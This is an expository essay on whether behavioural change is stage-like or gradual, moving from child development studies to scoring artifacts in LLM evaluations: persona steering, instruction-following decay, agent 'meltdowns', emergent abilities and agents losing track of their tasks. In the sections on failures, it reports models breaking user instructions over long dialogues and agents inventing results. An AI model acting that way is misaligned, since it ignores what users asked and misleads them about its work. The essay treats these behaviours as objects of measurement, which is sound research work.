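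*Variability in Single Digit Addition Problem-Solving Speed Over Time* describes how children doing simple addition tend to move over the years from guessing to counting out both numbers, then to counting on from one of them, and eventually to recalling the answer. But they mix these methods. *Cognitive Development Is a Reconstruction Process that May Follow Different Pathways* recounts a study by Siegler in which five-year-olds used eight different strategies for small sums. Every child used strategies other than her favourite, and a child might change strategy when the same problem came up again.

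Where did the staircase come from, then? According to Science News' *Learning in Waves*, traditional experiments filtered out this variety in order to find the typical strategy for each age. A small invented example shows how much that can do. Suppose a child has three strategies, and that two sets of odds double every year:

odds of counting against guessing = 2^(age − 5.5)

odds of recall against counting = 2^(age − 8.5)

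| Age | Guessing | Counting | Recall | Commonest strategy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 73% | 26% | 1% | Guessing |
| 5 | 57% | 40% | 4% | Guessing |
| 6 | 38% | 53% | 9% | Counting |
| 7 | 21% | 59% | 21% | Counting |
| 8 | 9% | 53% | 38% | Counting |
| 9 | 4% | 40% | 57% | Recall |
| 10 | 1% | 26% | 73% | Recall |

(Some rows don't add up to 100 because of rounding.)

The last column has three stages in a fixed order, with sharp boundaries between ages 5 and 6 and between ages 8 and 9. The other columns show no such stages. From each age to the next, 17 to 19 of every hundred answers shift to a more advanced strategy, whether or not the label changes. Between ages 5 and 9, the label is wrong for more than 40% of the child's answers.

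Even the number of stages depends on where the curves cross. If counting overtook guessing at age 7.5 instead of 5.5, and recall overtook counting at 6.5 instead of 8.5, counting would peak at 26% and never be the most common strategy. The child would still count on about a quarter of problems at age 7, but the last column would show only guessing followed by recall.

Boom (2015), in *A new visualization and conceptualization of categorical longitudinal development*, turned the waves into a statistical model with a single continuous scale underneath. Each child has a position f on the scale, and fixed thresholds τ separate the strategies. In its simplest form, the chance of using strategy j is

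P(j) = Φ(τⱼ − f) − Φ(τⱼ₋₁ − f)

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution, which rises smoothly from 0 to 1. As f increases steadily, the use of the lowest strategy falls, the use of the highest rises, and each strategy in between rises and then falls. Boom tried the model on 75 schoolchildren who watched marbles roll across a tilting box and answered questions about chance. The coding scheme had four levels of understanding, but the third was never the commonest, and Boom suggests that it might be better to drop it.

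None of this proves that development is always smooth. Boom points out that Siegler's well-known drawing of the waves is hypothetical. Counting and recalling are also different ways of finding an answer, and a child could switch suddenly from mostly one to mostly the other. *Investigating the development of causal inference by studying variability* tested children aged two to five on a range of problems about cause and effect. Three strategies, used at different ages, explained the pattern of answers better than one strategy that children carried out more and more accurately. This result doesn't show how abruptly any one child changes strategy.

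### The case for Piaget

Some critics attacked claims Piaget had not made. Lourenço and Machado's *In defense of Piaget's theory* (1996) answers ten common objections. They argue that Piaget cared about the order in which forms of reasoning appear and used ages only as rough indications, so a child who passes a task early does not refute him. They also deny that he predicted synchrony. On their reading, his structures classify forms of reasoning, and how soon a child applies a given form to weight or volume also depends on the material.

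Piaget's defenders are right about ages, as his remark about New Guinea shows. Their defence on synchrony, however, weakens the idea of a stage. If a structure doesn't predict when a child will solve the tasks that share it, the timing is not evidence for or against the structure. The stage then becomes a way of classifying answers, roughly as Brainerd said.

Karmiloff-Smith offered a stronger argument for real changes in how children think. Children under three can appear to conserve number because they don't look at the ends of the rows. At about four, they start attending to the layout and fail the task, then later pass it again. A single skill that only grows would not produce this dip, so the early and late successes must come from different processes. Comparing scores or stage labels alone is therefore not enough to establish whether a child's rule has changed.

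Researchers never completely agreed. In 1982 Flavell suggested that development might look more stage-like than many believed, "if only we knew how and where to look". He thought, for instance, that a child's limited capacity to process information might keep her abilities from reaching very different levels. Mounoud (1986), in *Similarities Between Developmental Sequences at Different Age Periods*, reopened the question eight years after Brainerd's article had seemed likely to close it.

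Recent data have not settled the dispute either. In a second study, Demetriou and colleagues tested 268 children twice, a year apart, and compared a strict-stage model with three alternatives, including one in which different abilities take priority during overlapping periods. They interpreted their results as favouring overlap, but the models differed little in how well they predicted data not used to fit them.

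The same study also searched for a short "window" of unusually fast change in each child. With a lenient threshold, 49% of children had one. With the strictest threshold, which allowed for the search having picked out each child's largest jump, 1% did. Neither figure is a good estimate for real children, because a statistical model had generated eight of the ten yearly measurements, but both came from the same set of curves, so the difference between them is due to the threshold.

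### Which tests carry over to model interactions

A fixed order can still be used to test for stages if the opposite order was possible. A conversation that starts with a greeting and ends with a farewell is no evidence of stages, because a greeting is by definition said at the start and a farewell at the end. Likewise, a model can abandon an instruction only after following it, so the order is guaranteed and only the abruptness of the change is worth testing.

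In the sequence from philosophy to gratitude to bliss, the definitions partly fix the first step. Two copies can't thank each other for a deep conversation until they have had one, although a chat model can thank someone in its first reply. The definitions allow spiritual language to come before the thanks, so the second step is better evidence of real stages if it holds within single runs. Analysts should decide which orders are possible before they read the transcripts, because almost any order looks inevitable afterwards.

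Piaget's idea of a structure behind many tasks is still useful as a requirement that independent measures change abruptly at about the same turn. A high correlation between the measures doesn't show this, because message length and emoji use may both rise gradually over a run, just as classification skill and shoe size both rise over childhood. The analyst needs to compare the changes from turn to turn. As with décalage in children, a model that drops a formatting rule at turn 10 and a rule about tone at turn 30 has not entered a general "forgetful stage" at either point.

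Kendler's standard applies to explanations. "The model sent only emoji because it had reached the bliss phase" is circular if the reader identified the phase by the emoji. The label would be justified if it predicted something else, such as whether the model would still take up a practical request at that point in the run.

The mistake that overlapping waves expose is especially easy to make with transcripts, because an annotator, human or machine, records each turn's dominant theme. Suppose the seven rows of the addition table are successive blocks of five turns, and the three strategies are the shares of text about philosophy, gratitude and spiritual unity. The annotator will report ten turns of philosophy, fifteen of gratitude and ten of spiritual unity, with abrupt transitions at turns 11 and 26. If the annotator recorded the shares instead, the first "transition" would be a shift of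 19 percentage points between neighbouring blocks, compared with shifts of 17 points just before and after it.

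## Can the scoring of behaviour turn a smooth change into a jump?

Recording only the dominant theme of each turn can make a gradual change look abrupt. A plain probability can have a similar effect, even though it can take any value between 0 and 1, and a yes-or-no score makes the effect stronger.

### Log-odds and the S-shaped curve

The odds of a behaviour are its probability p divided by the probability of its absence. The log-odds are the natural logarithm of that ratio:

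log-odds = ln(p / (1 − p)),  p = 1 / (1 + e^(−log-odds))

Log-odds of zero mean an even chance. The scale suits language models because a model scores every possible next token before the software draws one, and the log-odds between two tokens are the difference between their raw scores. Evidence also adds up on this scale, since each independent piece shifts the log-odds by its own fixed amount.

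Suppose the log-odds of some new behaviour start at −5 and rise by 0.5 every turn.

| Turn | Log-odds | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | −5 | 0.007 |
| 4 | −3 | 0.047 |
| 6 | −2 | 0.119 |
| 8 | −1 | 0.269 |
| 10 | 0 | 0.500 |
| 12 | 1 | 0.731 |
| 14 | 2 | 0.881 |
| 16 | 3 | 0.953 |
| 20 | 5 | 0.993 |

About three quarters of the rise in probability happens between turns 6 and 14. The probability rises by 12 percentage points from turn 9 to turn 10, more than it rises from turn 0 to turn 6. An analyst could easily report an abrupt boundary here, although the log-odds change by the same amount at every turn.

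A yes-or-no score makes the change look even more abrupt. If the analyst records only the more likely outcome at each turn, the record is "no" up to turn 9, a tie at turn 10 and "yes" from turn 11. If the analyst instead records what the model does in one run, 82% of runs will not show the behaviour at all in turns 0 to 5, and 82% will show it at every turn from 15 to 20. The typical record is an unbroken block without the behaviour, a short mixed stretch and an unbroken block with it. Small samples can also make the behaviour look impossible at first when it is only rare. With 20 runs, there is an 87% chance that none shows it at turn 0.

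Some jumps remain after converting to log-odds. In the earlier example of a true switch from 90% to 20%, the log-odds drop from 2.2 to −1.4 in a single turn and are flat before and after.

But log-odds have distortions too. A steady drift of 2 percentage points a turn is a straight line in probability but a curve in log-odds, with steps of about 0.2 at the start and 0.08 in the middle. A rise from 0.01% to 0.1% covers the same distance in log-odds as a rise from 24% to 76%, though few users would notice the first. No scale is right for every purpose. A smooth change of scale can make a change look steeper or gentler, but it can't create or remove a true break. Nothing can be observed between turns, so the practical test for a jump is whether one step is much larger than its neighbours on more than one reasonable scale.

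### Two personas and a graded belief

The worked example resembles what Bigelow, Wurgaft and colleagues (2026) found in real models in *Belief Dynamics Reveal the Dual Nature of In-Context Learning and Activation Steering*. They gave Llama-3.1-8B a list of statements, asking whether each was something the model would say, with the answers already filled in to fit a persona, such as someone who believes life has no meaning. Then they asked about a new statement and read the probability of the persona's answer directly from the model's scores for "Yes" and "No". As they added examples, the probability barely moved at first, then rose quickly and levelled off.

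Their formula for the log-odds after N examples is

log-odds = b + γN^(1−α)

Here b is the model's log-odds before it has seen any examples, γ is the strength of the evidence, and α controls how quickly further examples lose value. If α is zero, every example counts equally. In an invented case with b = −5, γ = 1 and α = 0.5, the log-odds are −5 plus the square root of N, so the probability is 12% after 9 examples, 50% after 25 and 88% after 49.

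Bigelow and colleagues also steered the model, which means adding a fixed direction to its internal activations while it runs. They computed the direction by subtracting the model's average activations in one set of texts from its average activations in a contrasting set. Steering with strength m adds a further term, a·m, to the log-odds. The crossover, where the persona's answer becomes the more likely one, therefore moves to

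N* = (−(a·m + b) / γ)^(1/(1−α))

In the invented case, steering that adds 1 to the log-odds moves the crossover from 25 examples to 16, and steering that subtracts 1 moves it to 36. So a small change in steering can change behaviour a lot near the crossover, even though the model has no special threshold at 25 examples.

The formula predicted behaviour at steering strengths that Bigelow and colleagues had held out of the fit, with an average correlation of 0.98 over five personas. But curves that rise from near 0 to near 1 tend to correlate highly whatever their shape, so a high correlation can't show whether the change is smooth. Over the 21 turns of the worked example, the S-shaped curve has a correlation of 0.97 with a straight line and 0.93 with a sudden step at turn 10. The formula, which has only four adjustable numbers, also predicted how the crossover would shift under steering (r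 = 0.97). This is better evidence, because a fixed switching point would not shift at all.

The fit has other limits. Bigelow and colleagues fitted averages over many contexts and found that the formula describes these averages better than it describes the raw data. They tested models with 7 to 9 billion parameters, and steering had no clear effect on some other models, such as Phi-4-mini. The pattern also did not hold when steering was very strong.

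This account has two discrete hypotheses, that the persona is speaking and that it isn't, with a continuous degree of belief in each. The discreteness comes from the set-up. Bigelow and colleagues define the second hypothesis as everything that is not the persona, and the questions allow only two answers, so a third persona or a blend of two could not have appeared. They name this restriction to binary concepts as a limitation.

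Kowalyshyn, Duggan and colleagues (2026), in *Belief or Circuitry?*, looked for representations of two hypotheses inside Llama-3.1-8B. They generated word sequences by random walks on one of two 16-word maps, a grid or a ring, and asked the model to predict a word that could come next. Then they mixed stretches from both maps in one context. With an even mix, they could recover both maps at the same time from separate directions in the model's activations. Adding a "grid minus ring" direction to the activations moved the model's predictions about 45% of the way from one map to the other.

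This fits the idea of discrete hypotheses with graded weights, and it would mean that the question of which of two states a model is in may not have a single answer. But this support is limited. The mixed contexts contained both maps, so a model that represents both is not necessarily undecided between them. The activations also matched the ring slightly less well as the context grew, with the researchers' score, where lower is better, rising from 0.785 to 0.828. The researchers conclude that the model probably combines some inference about the overall map with simpler copying of recent transitions.

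Both experiments supplied the whole context from outside, whereas in a real conversation the model's own answers become part of the context. Suppose each answer that fits the persona raises the log-odds by some amount and each answer that doesn't fit lowers them by the same amount. The log-odds then rise on average when the probability is above one half and fall when it is below. Runs would tend to move towards one extreme or the other. A continuous belief could produce two distinct kinds of run in this way, but neither experiment tested this.

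### The first broken instruction

A small exploratory experiment with Llama-3.1-70B seems to show sudden change rather than smooth drift. A student ran 26 dialogues, each with an instruction for the model to follow, and recorded the model's activations every five turns up to turn 30. The model broke its instruction in 21 dialogues, most often around turn 10, and the student classed 20 of these failures as sharp. In 14 of the 26 dialogues, the instruction was never to use contractions such as "don't", and the model broke it in nine.

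A message either contains a contraction or it doesn't, so every failed dialogue has a first violation at a definite turn. This would be true even if the chance of a contraction were the same at every turn. Calling the failure sharp adds information only if the model's tendency to use contractions also changed at that turn.

Scoring whole messages makes matters worse, because one slip is enough. Suppose a message has 20 places where a contraction is possible.

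| Chance of a contraction at each place | Chance that the message breaks the rule |
|---|---|
| 0.5% | 10% |
| 2% | 33% |
| 5% | 64% |
| 10% | 88% |

A model that still writes the full form 95% of the time would fail in most of its messages.

First violations also cluster even when the underlying change is smooth. If the behaviour in the worked example is breaking an instruction, half of all runs have had their first violation by turn 8, when the chance of a violation on that turn is still below 50%. About 77% of first violations fall between turns 6 and 11. An analyst who collected many such runs would find a common breaking point, even though the log-odds rise at a constant rate throughout.

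The gaps between readings could also explain why turn 10 stands out. Anything that happens from turn 6 to turn 10 first appears in the activation reading at turn 10. In the worked example, 69% of first violations fall in those five turns. The probability of a violation is 8% at turn 5, 50% at turn 10 and 92% at turn 15, so three readings of a steady process would look like "before", "during" and "after".

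The student found no rise in the variance of the activations before failures. Researchers sometimes look for one because many systems recover more slowly from small disturbances as they approach a tipping point, and so fluctuate more. Its absence is weak evidence here. A dialogue that broke at turn 10 had only one earlier reading, and nobody can measure growing fluctuations within a run from a single reading. (A rise in the variance of a yes-or-no score would not have been a warning sign either, since that variance is p(1 − p) and peaks at a probability of one half under perfectly smooth drift.)

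Some evidence came from the model's activations. Those from dialogues that failed fell into three well-separated groups, with a silhouette score of 0.606, while those from dialogues that held scored only 0.209. The student took this to mean that failure is an attractor into which the model collapses. But three separate groups do not show a collapse into one state, especially when they contain 16, 4 and 1 cases.

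A better measure would be to add the same unfinished sentence to a copy of the context at every turn and read the log-odds of "don't" against "do not" at the same place. If the log-odds rise steadily from turn 1, the first contraction is an ordinary product of drift. If they stay flat until the first contraction appears and then jump, the contraction itself may have changed what the model does next. That would be a real break, as the student guessed.

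### A meltdown defined by four tools

Researchers who study software agents have also proposed thresholds. In *Beyond pass@1*, Khanal, Tao and Zhou (2026) ran ten models on 396 tasks and measured what they call the meltdown onset point, where a model goes from coherent, though possibly mistaken, work to incoherent behaviour such as repeating the same tool calls or inventing results.

They detect it from the entropy of the agent's last five tool calls, which measures how evenly the calls are spread over different tools:

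H = −Σ pᵢ log₂ pᵢ

where pᵢ is the share of the five calls that went to tool i. The meltdown begins at the first step where H is above 1.711 bits and also higher than it was five steps earlier. This sounds like a fine measurement, but five calls can produce only seven values of H:

| Pattern of five calls | Entropy in bits | Above the threshold? |
|---|---|---|
| One tool, five times | 0 | No |
| Two tools, 4 + 1 | 0.72 | No |
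| Two tools, 3 + 2 | 0.97 | No |
| Three tools, 3 + 1 + 1 | 1.37 | No |
| Three tools, 2 + 2 + 1 | 1.52 | No |
| Four tools, 2 + 1 + 1 + 1 | 1.92 | Yes |
| Five tools, once each | 2.32 | Yes |

The threshold of 1.711 bits therefore means "four or more different tools in five calls". An agent that lists a directory, reads a file, searches the web, writes a file and runs a command gets the highest possible score, though this could be a sensible way to do the task. An agent stuck on one tool scores zero and can never melt down by this definition, even though repeating calls is one of the symptoms that Khanal, Tao and Zhou describe. Their example of disorganised behaviour, "read, write, read, search, read, write", uses only three tools and doesn't reach the threshold either.

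The second condition was originally meant to detect a sudden spike in entropy. But the calibration set the required rise to zero, so a single extra tool can be enough to meet it.

An agent whose habits never change would also meet the definition of a "meltdown". Suppose an agent picks each call at random, reading a file 40% of the time and using each of three other tools 20% of the time. The chance that five calls include all four tools is 60 × 0.4 × 0.2 × 0.2 × 0.2, or 19%. If we also require higher entropy than in the previous five calls, the chance is about 16% at any given step from the tenth on. A long enough run will therefore almost certainly include a "meltdown".

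This offers a simple explanation for a result that Khanal and colleagues call a paradox. DeepSeek V3 and MiniMax M2.5 did best on the longest tasks but also had the most meltdowns, in 19% and 13% of runs. No other model had more than 4%. Khanal and colleagues suggest that strong models try more ambitious strategies, which sometimes spiral out of control. It's also possible that strong models use a wider range of tools because the work requires it, and that the measure counts this competent variety as a meltdown. A first step towards distinguishing these explanations would be to compare the results of runs with and without a "meltdown" for the same model and task.

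Thresholds like this are common because analysts need a definition before they can count anything. *Relational Intervention During Functional Collapse in Large Language Models* (2026) defines collapse as at least five attempts and an entropy at least 1.5 standard deviations above baseline, and calls this one of several reasonable definitions. If a collapse starts at turn 12 under one reasonable definition and at turn 19 under another, the transcript alone does not determine when it started.

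### The dispute over emergent abilities

Researchers have long argued about whether scoring creates jumps, but their argument was about the size of models rather than the length of conversations. They called abilities emergent if they seemed to be absent in small models and to appear suddenly in larger ones. For example, the survey *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* (Berti, Giorgi and Kasneci, 2025) reports that accuracy on three-digit addition was 1% for a model with 6 billion parameters, 8% for one with 13 billion and 80% for one with 175 billion.

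In 2023, Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo, in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?*, argued that the scoring was responsible. If an answer has L tokens, each correct with probability p, and the score counts only perfect answers, then

accuracy ≈ p^L,  expected number of wrong tokens ≈ L(1 − p)

If each token in a five-token answer has an independent probability p of being right, raising p from 0.5 to 0.7 to 0.9 raises the chance that the whole answer is right from 3% to 17% to 59%. The expected number of wrong tokens falls in equal steps, from 2.5 to 1.5 to 0.5. The arithmetic is the same as in the table of contractions.

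Schaeffer and colleagues found both patterns in real outputs from the GPT-3 family. Scores for multiplication and addition jumped when only exact answers counted, but improved smoothly when the score was based on the number of wrong tokens. With more test questions, even small models scored above chance, so some of the apparent zeros came from tests that were too short. In a large collection of benchmark tasks, more than 92% of the claimed emergent abilities appeared under two scores, one for exact matches and one for correct multiple-choice answers. The team also created "emergent" abilities in image models by choosing a suitable score.

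This proves that scoring can create a jump, but not that every jump comes from scoring, and critics soon found apparent exceptions. *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (2024) tested models on two sets of exam questions at different points in their training. Performance still rose suddenly once the models' general prediction error fell below a certain level, whether measured by accuracy, the probability of the correct answer or the Brier score (the squared error of the predicted probabilities).

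But a continuous score can produce an S-shaped curve. In the worked example, the probability is continuous, and most of its rise happens within eight turns. The squared error of the predicted probability, another continuous score, falls from 0.91 at turn 4 to 0.07 at turn 12. The result rules out the crudest kind of threshold effect, but the log-odds may still have changed steadily.

The loss, −ln p, shows slow progress that is hard to see in the probability p, because when p is small, the loss falls by almost the same amount as the log-odds rise. In the worked example, the loss falls from 5.0 to 2.1 over the first six turns, while the probability rises only to 12%. A jump that also appears in the loss is therefore harder to attribute to the scoring.

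Gu, Lyu and colleagues (2025), in *Data Mixing Can Induce Phase Transitions in Knowledge Acquisition*, found such jumps. They trained models on ordinary web text mixed with invented biographies, then tested how many biographical facts the models had memorised. A model with 410 million parameters remembered almost none of the facts when biographies made up 30% or less of the training text, but about 80% of them at 40%. Longer training barely helped below the threshold. A smaller model trained on text with 20% biographies still had near-zero accuracy after seeing each biography about 3,000 times. The transition also appeared in the loss on new text.

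Gu and colleagues explain why a smooth cause can have an abrupt effect here. A model has limited capacity, and training uses it wherever it reduces the total error most. While biographies are rare, storing more about web text reduces the error more. As the share of biographies grows, the benefit of storing them rises smoothly until it exceeds the benefit of storing more about web text, and the best use of the capacity then changes abruptly. The theory also predicts how the threshold depends on model size, and experiments confirmed the prediction. The explanation therefore meets the standard that Brainerd set for stage theories.

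Another kind of jump can appear when researchers train the same model many times. In *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities*, Zhao, Qin and colleagues (2025; a different Zhao from the one who studied agents' hazards) trained 200 copies of a small model at each of several sizes to add long numbers. Copies of the same size differed only in their random seed, which sets the initial weights and the order of the training data. At many sizes, the results had two peaks, one for copies that had learned the skill and one for copies that had not.

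Zhao and colleagues got a similar result with 80 copies of a Qwen model. They randomised the final layers, then trained the copies on a mixture of news and multiple-choice questions. When the questions made up a tenth of the training text, the copies' scores on a multiple-choice exam formed two peaks. Some copies scored near zero, and these had not learned to answer in the required format. Others scored at least 25%, the level of random guessing. The two peaks remained when they replaced accuracy with the loss, and a statistical test rejected a single peak (p < 0.001). The copies' ordinary training loss, by contrast, had only one peak.

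In these experiments, each copy has either learned the skill or not, and that difference is real, but the share of copies that succeed changes gradually with size. If researchers train only one model of each size, the ability will seem to appear suddenly at whatever size the first success happens to occur. However, the two peaks themselves did appear abruptly, once the models had a certain minimum depth or width.

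*Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) still describes the suddenness of emergent abilities as contested. Berti and colleagues report that Sun and Wang re-analysed thousands of public models and found no sharp transition on any of twelve benchmarks, though pooling so many different models could itself smooth out jumps. They also cite Krakauer, Krakauer and Mitchell, who argue that no performance curve, smooth or abrupt, can settle the matter without evidence of a reorganisation inside the model.

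All of these results compare different trained models, whereas a model's weights stay the same throughout a conversation, so the results can't show that behaviour jumps within a conversation. They do show that a jump on a yes-or-no score is weak evidence of a break, and that finding a smooth mechanism behind one jump doesn't justify dismissing all the others.

### Reporting a continuous measure beside the threshold

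Thresholds still matter because users often care about them. An agent that deletes the wrong file has failed, however close it came to choosing the right one. *Why are LLMs' abilities emergent?* (2025) interprets Schaeffer and colleagues as allowing yes-or-no scores while showing that a change that is hard to predict on one score may be easy to predict on another.

It is sensible to report a continuous measure alongside the threshold, for the same turns of the same runs. The threshold marks the turn at which the behaviour starts to matter to someone, and the continuous measure helps show whether anything unusual happened at that turn.

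The smooth score and the score that jumps have to measure the same behaviour, which is not always easy to arrange. Berti and colleagues object to counting wrong tokens in arithmetic because an answer of 2724 instead of 9724 has only one wrong token but is off by 7,000. Similarly, the average length of an agent's messages may change smoothly while its choice of tools changes abruptly, so a smooth curve for message length is not evidence against a jump in tool choice.

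Moving the threshold is another easy check. In the worked example, the probability first exceeds 10% at turn 6, 50% at turn 11 and 90% at turn 15, so the choice of threshold can move the supposed break by nine turns. In the run that switches from 90% to 20%, every threshold between those two values puts the break at turn 23.

When a developer's interface doesn't reveal token probabilities, an experimenter can save the context at a given turn, generate the next turn 100 times and count how often the behaviour occurs. If the probability is near 50%, this estimates the log-odds with a standard error of about 0.2, which is small enough to detect steps of 0.5 over two or three turns. At 5% the standard error is nearly 0.5, and if the behaviour never occurs in 100 attempts, the log-odds have no finite estimate. Slow drift is easiest to miss in the early, apparently flat part of a run, so that part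 needs the most samples.

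## What does an average over many runs say about a single run?

Researchers usually report an average over many runs because a single run is noisy, especially when each turn yields only a yes or a no. But an average can hide an abrupt change that happens in every run. It can also seem to show a collapse when nothing changes within any single run.

### How a hundred jumps become a ramp

Take the earlier run in which the chance of following an instruction switches from 90% to 20% in a single turn. Suppose that 100 runs each do this once, with the switches spread evenly from turn 5 to turn 35. About three runs switch at every turn, so the average falls along a straight ramp:

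average at turn t = 90 − 70 × (t − 4) / 31

| Turn | Runs that have not switched yet | Average chance of following the instruction |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 100% | 90% |
| 12 | 74% | 72% |
| 20 | 48% | 54% |
| 28 | 23% | 36% |
| 35 | 0% | 20% |

The average falls by 2.3 points a turn, which is hard to distinguish from the steady drift of 2 points a turn in the table of six shapes. At turn 20 the average is 54%, but no single run is near 54%.

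The same records can show that individual runs don't follow the average. If every run had drifted along the average, about 30% of runs would follow the instruction at both turn 19 and turn 20. When runs switch instead, 42% do, because runs that haven't switched mostly comply both times and runs that have switched mostly fail both times. Lasting differences between runs would produce a similar excess, so the analyst also has to compare early and late turns of the same run.

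Averaging neighbouring turns within one run also makes a break look gradual. In a ten-turn moving average, the switch from 90% to 20% appears as a decline of 7 points a turn over ten turns.

### Abrupt learners behind smooth learning curves

Psychologists ran into this problem with learning curves, which show how performance improves with practice. William Estes warned in 1956 that an average curve could come from an infinite variety of individual curves (cited in Smith and Ell, 2015, *One Giant Leap for Categorizers*). Averaging does preserve some shapes, such as straight lines, but the average alone can't show whether the individual curves had such a shape.

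Gallistel, Fairhurst and Balsam (2004), in *The Learning Curve*, re-examined the records of individual animals in several standard experiments, including pigeons that learned to peck a lit key and mice that learned to find a platform in a pool. The group curves rose gradually, but most individual animals went from the untrained level to the trained level abruptly, often in nearly a single step, and at different times. Gallistel and colleagues concluded that the gradual curve was an artifact of averaging. They also noted that an association might still grow smoothly, with only a tiny part of its growth visible in behaviour. An abrupt change in an individual record therefore doesn't prove that its cause was abrupt, just as steadily rising log-odds can look like a jump.

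A smooth average can also hide steps in how individual people improve. The Psychonomic Society's *Power Steps to Perfection* describes four practice tasks in which the group curves were smooth and fitted a simple mathematical law very well. But a smooth curve best described only 14% to 22% of the participants, depending on the task, while the others improved in steps.

Not every smooth average hides jumps, though. In *Behavior Stability and Individual Differences in Pavlovian Extended Conditioning*, some animals responded more and more over a long period, without an obvious step, while others fluctuated so much that no curve was visible. Of the 15 experimental animals with an estimate, 7 fluctuated wildly, by a criterion described in the study as arbitrary. For animals like these, the individual record shows the shape of learning no better than the average does. Estes returned to this trade-off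 in Estes and Maddox (2005), *Risks of drawing inferences about cognitive processes from model fits*, which compares the risks of fitting a model to individuals and to averages.

The answer can also depend on what the researcher measures. In *Slow or sudden*, Moore and Kuchibhotla (2022) describe mice that had to lick after one tone and hold back after another. During training with a water reward, the mice seemed to learn the difference slowly. On occasional trials without a reward, they told the tones apart much earlier. Moore and Kuchibhotla conclude that the mice learned the rule quickly but were slow to act on it when water was available. The mice also began to hesitate after the wrong tone well before they stopped licking after it. Similarly, a model could keep writing messages that follow an instruction for many turns after the probability of a breach has started to rise.

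### Lining the runs up at their jumps

One remedy is to align the runs at the change, instead of at the start, before averaging them. Smith and Ell demonstrated this with 50 simulated learners, each of whom went from guessing to near-perfect accuracy in one step, at widely scattered times. The ordinary average rose smoothly, but the sudden jump reappeared when they aligned the learners at the point where each began a long stretch of blocks with at least five of six answers right.

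They applied the method to real people who had to work out a rule for sorting striped patterns. Average accuracy rose by 40 percentage points from one block of six trials to the next. ALCOVE, an influential learning model that adjusts in small steps, could not reproduce this increase.

However, alignment can create a jump even when the underlying rate is constant. If an analyst takes the earlier model with a constant 5% chance of a breach and lines up many of its runs at the first breach, the breach rate is 0% before that turn, because no breach can come before the first one. It is 100% on that turn and 5% afterwards.

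Smith and Ell checked for this by simulating 676 combinations of true accuracy before and after the change, 10,000 times each, and processing the results the same way as the human data. People's measured accuracies, about 55% before and 96% after, corresponded to true accuracies of about 56% and 96%. The bias was negligible because people close to guessing seldom reach the criterion by luck. The risk of bias would be much greater for a fall in compliance from 80% to 70%, so anyone who aligns model runs at a first failure should repeat the check with rates like those in their data.

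### A collapse without a break

The opposite error arises in tasks where every step must succeed. If each step succeeds independently with probability 0.97, a run of n steps succeeds with probability 0.97ⁿ.

| Steps | 2 | 4 | 8 | 16 | 32 | 64 | 128 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Successful runs | 94% | 89% | 78% | 61% | 38% | 14% | 2% |

At 100 steps the figure is 5%, although step 100 is exactly as likely to succeed as step 1. A graph that spaces these lengths evenly is high and nearly flat on the left, drops sharply in the middle and is low and nearly flat on the right, so the agent appears to work well until it reaches a breaking point somewhere after step 8. On an axis that counts single steps, the curve is steepest at the very beginning and flattens from there, so the sharp drop in the middle comes from doubling the lengths.

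Survival analysis, which medical researchers use to study the time until death or relapse, keeps the two apart. If T is the turn of the first failure and h(t) is the hazard at turn t (the chance of failing then, given no failure before), the survival curve S is

S(t) = P(T > t) = (1 − h(1)) × (1 − h(2)) × … × (1 − h(t))

The survival curve gives the share of runs that have not failed by the end of turn t. It can never rise, so a fall is not evidence that anything has changed. Evidence of a change has to come from the hazard. When the hazard is constant, the logarithm of the survival curve falls in a straight line.

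Whether a run has a distinct before and after is a separate question from whether late turns are riskier than early ones. Suppose an agent has a 3% chance at every step of losing track of its task, and never recovers once it has. Every failed run then has a before and an after, even though an agent still on track is no more likely to lose track at step 90 than at step 1. Now suppose the chance of a slip rises from 1% to 5% over the run, but the agent recovers from each slip at once. Slips are then five times as likely at the end as at the start, but no run has a lasting change that divides it in two. A survival curve ends each run at its first failure, so it can help show whether late turns are riskier, but not whether the change in a run lasts.

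### A phase transition or a constant rate?

Two studies from 2026 appear to disagree about how agents fail. Song and Cai (2026), in *World-Model Collapse as a Phase Transition*, compare failure to water that warms without visible change and then boils. Mittal (2026), in *How Fast Do Agents Rot?*, finds that success follows a geometric law, shrinking by the same factor with every added step.

Song and Cai gave agents simulated puzzles whose true state they knew at every step. In the main puzzle, an agent moved objects between rooms and containers. They varied the number of things the agent had to track (5, 10, 20 or 40) and the number of conditions that linked them. They ran each of the 16 combinations 100 times, with a limit of 40 steps per run. Claude Haiku 4.5 always succeeded with 5 things to track and never with 20 or more. In a finer scan, the boundary between success and failure was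 at about 14 things for this model, 19 for GPT-4o mini and 10 for Llama 3 70B.

Mittal kept the kind of task fixed and varied its length. Nine models produced 10,664 runs on four families of tasks, such as updating account balances, editing a short string repeatedly or following a hidden chain by looking up one link at a time. Mittal compared a geometric curve with a straight line and a threshold for each of the 36 pairs of model and task family, and the geometric curve fit the results best in 28 of them.

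Song and Cai reason that if errors only accumulated, success should decline fairly gradually as tasks get harder, so they test for drops of more than 30 points between neighbouring settings. But accumulating errors can also produce such drops. In the following invented example, the chance of an error at each step rises smoothly with the number of items (0.012% times the number squared), and a single error ruins the run.

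| Items to track | Error per step | Success, 8 steps | Success, 16 steps | Success, 40 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.3% | 98% | 95% | 89% |
| 10 | 1.2% | 91% | 82% | 62% |
| 20 | 4.8% | 67% | 46% | 14% |
| 40 | 19.2% | 18% | 3% | 0% |

The last column drops by 48 points between 10 and 20 items, enough to pass the test in a typical experiment with 100 runs per setting. The values along each row follow a geometric law. Song and Cai changed the error rate, and Mittal changed the number of steps over which it compounds, so the two studies' main results don't conflict.

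The real results for Claude Haiku 4.5 are steeper than the example. For the model to go from no failures in 100 runs to no successes in 100 runs while the number of items only quadrupled, its error rate per step would have to rise more than a hundredfold, or somewhat less if the larger puzzles also take more steps. This is better evidence for a narrow boundary than the 30-point test. Song and Cai chose their main puzzle partly because success in a small pilot dropped by at least 20 points between neighbouring settings, which makes steep drops there less surprising. But the other two puzzles also went from success to failure.

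Even a real boundary at 14 items would not be a stage in a run. Song and Cai fixed the number of items before each run began, so no agent crossed the boundary during a run. An agent on a real project might cross it as files and open questions accumulate, but testing that would require a separate experiment.

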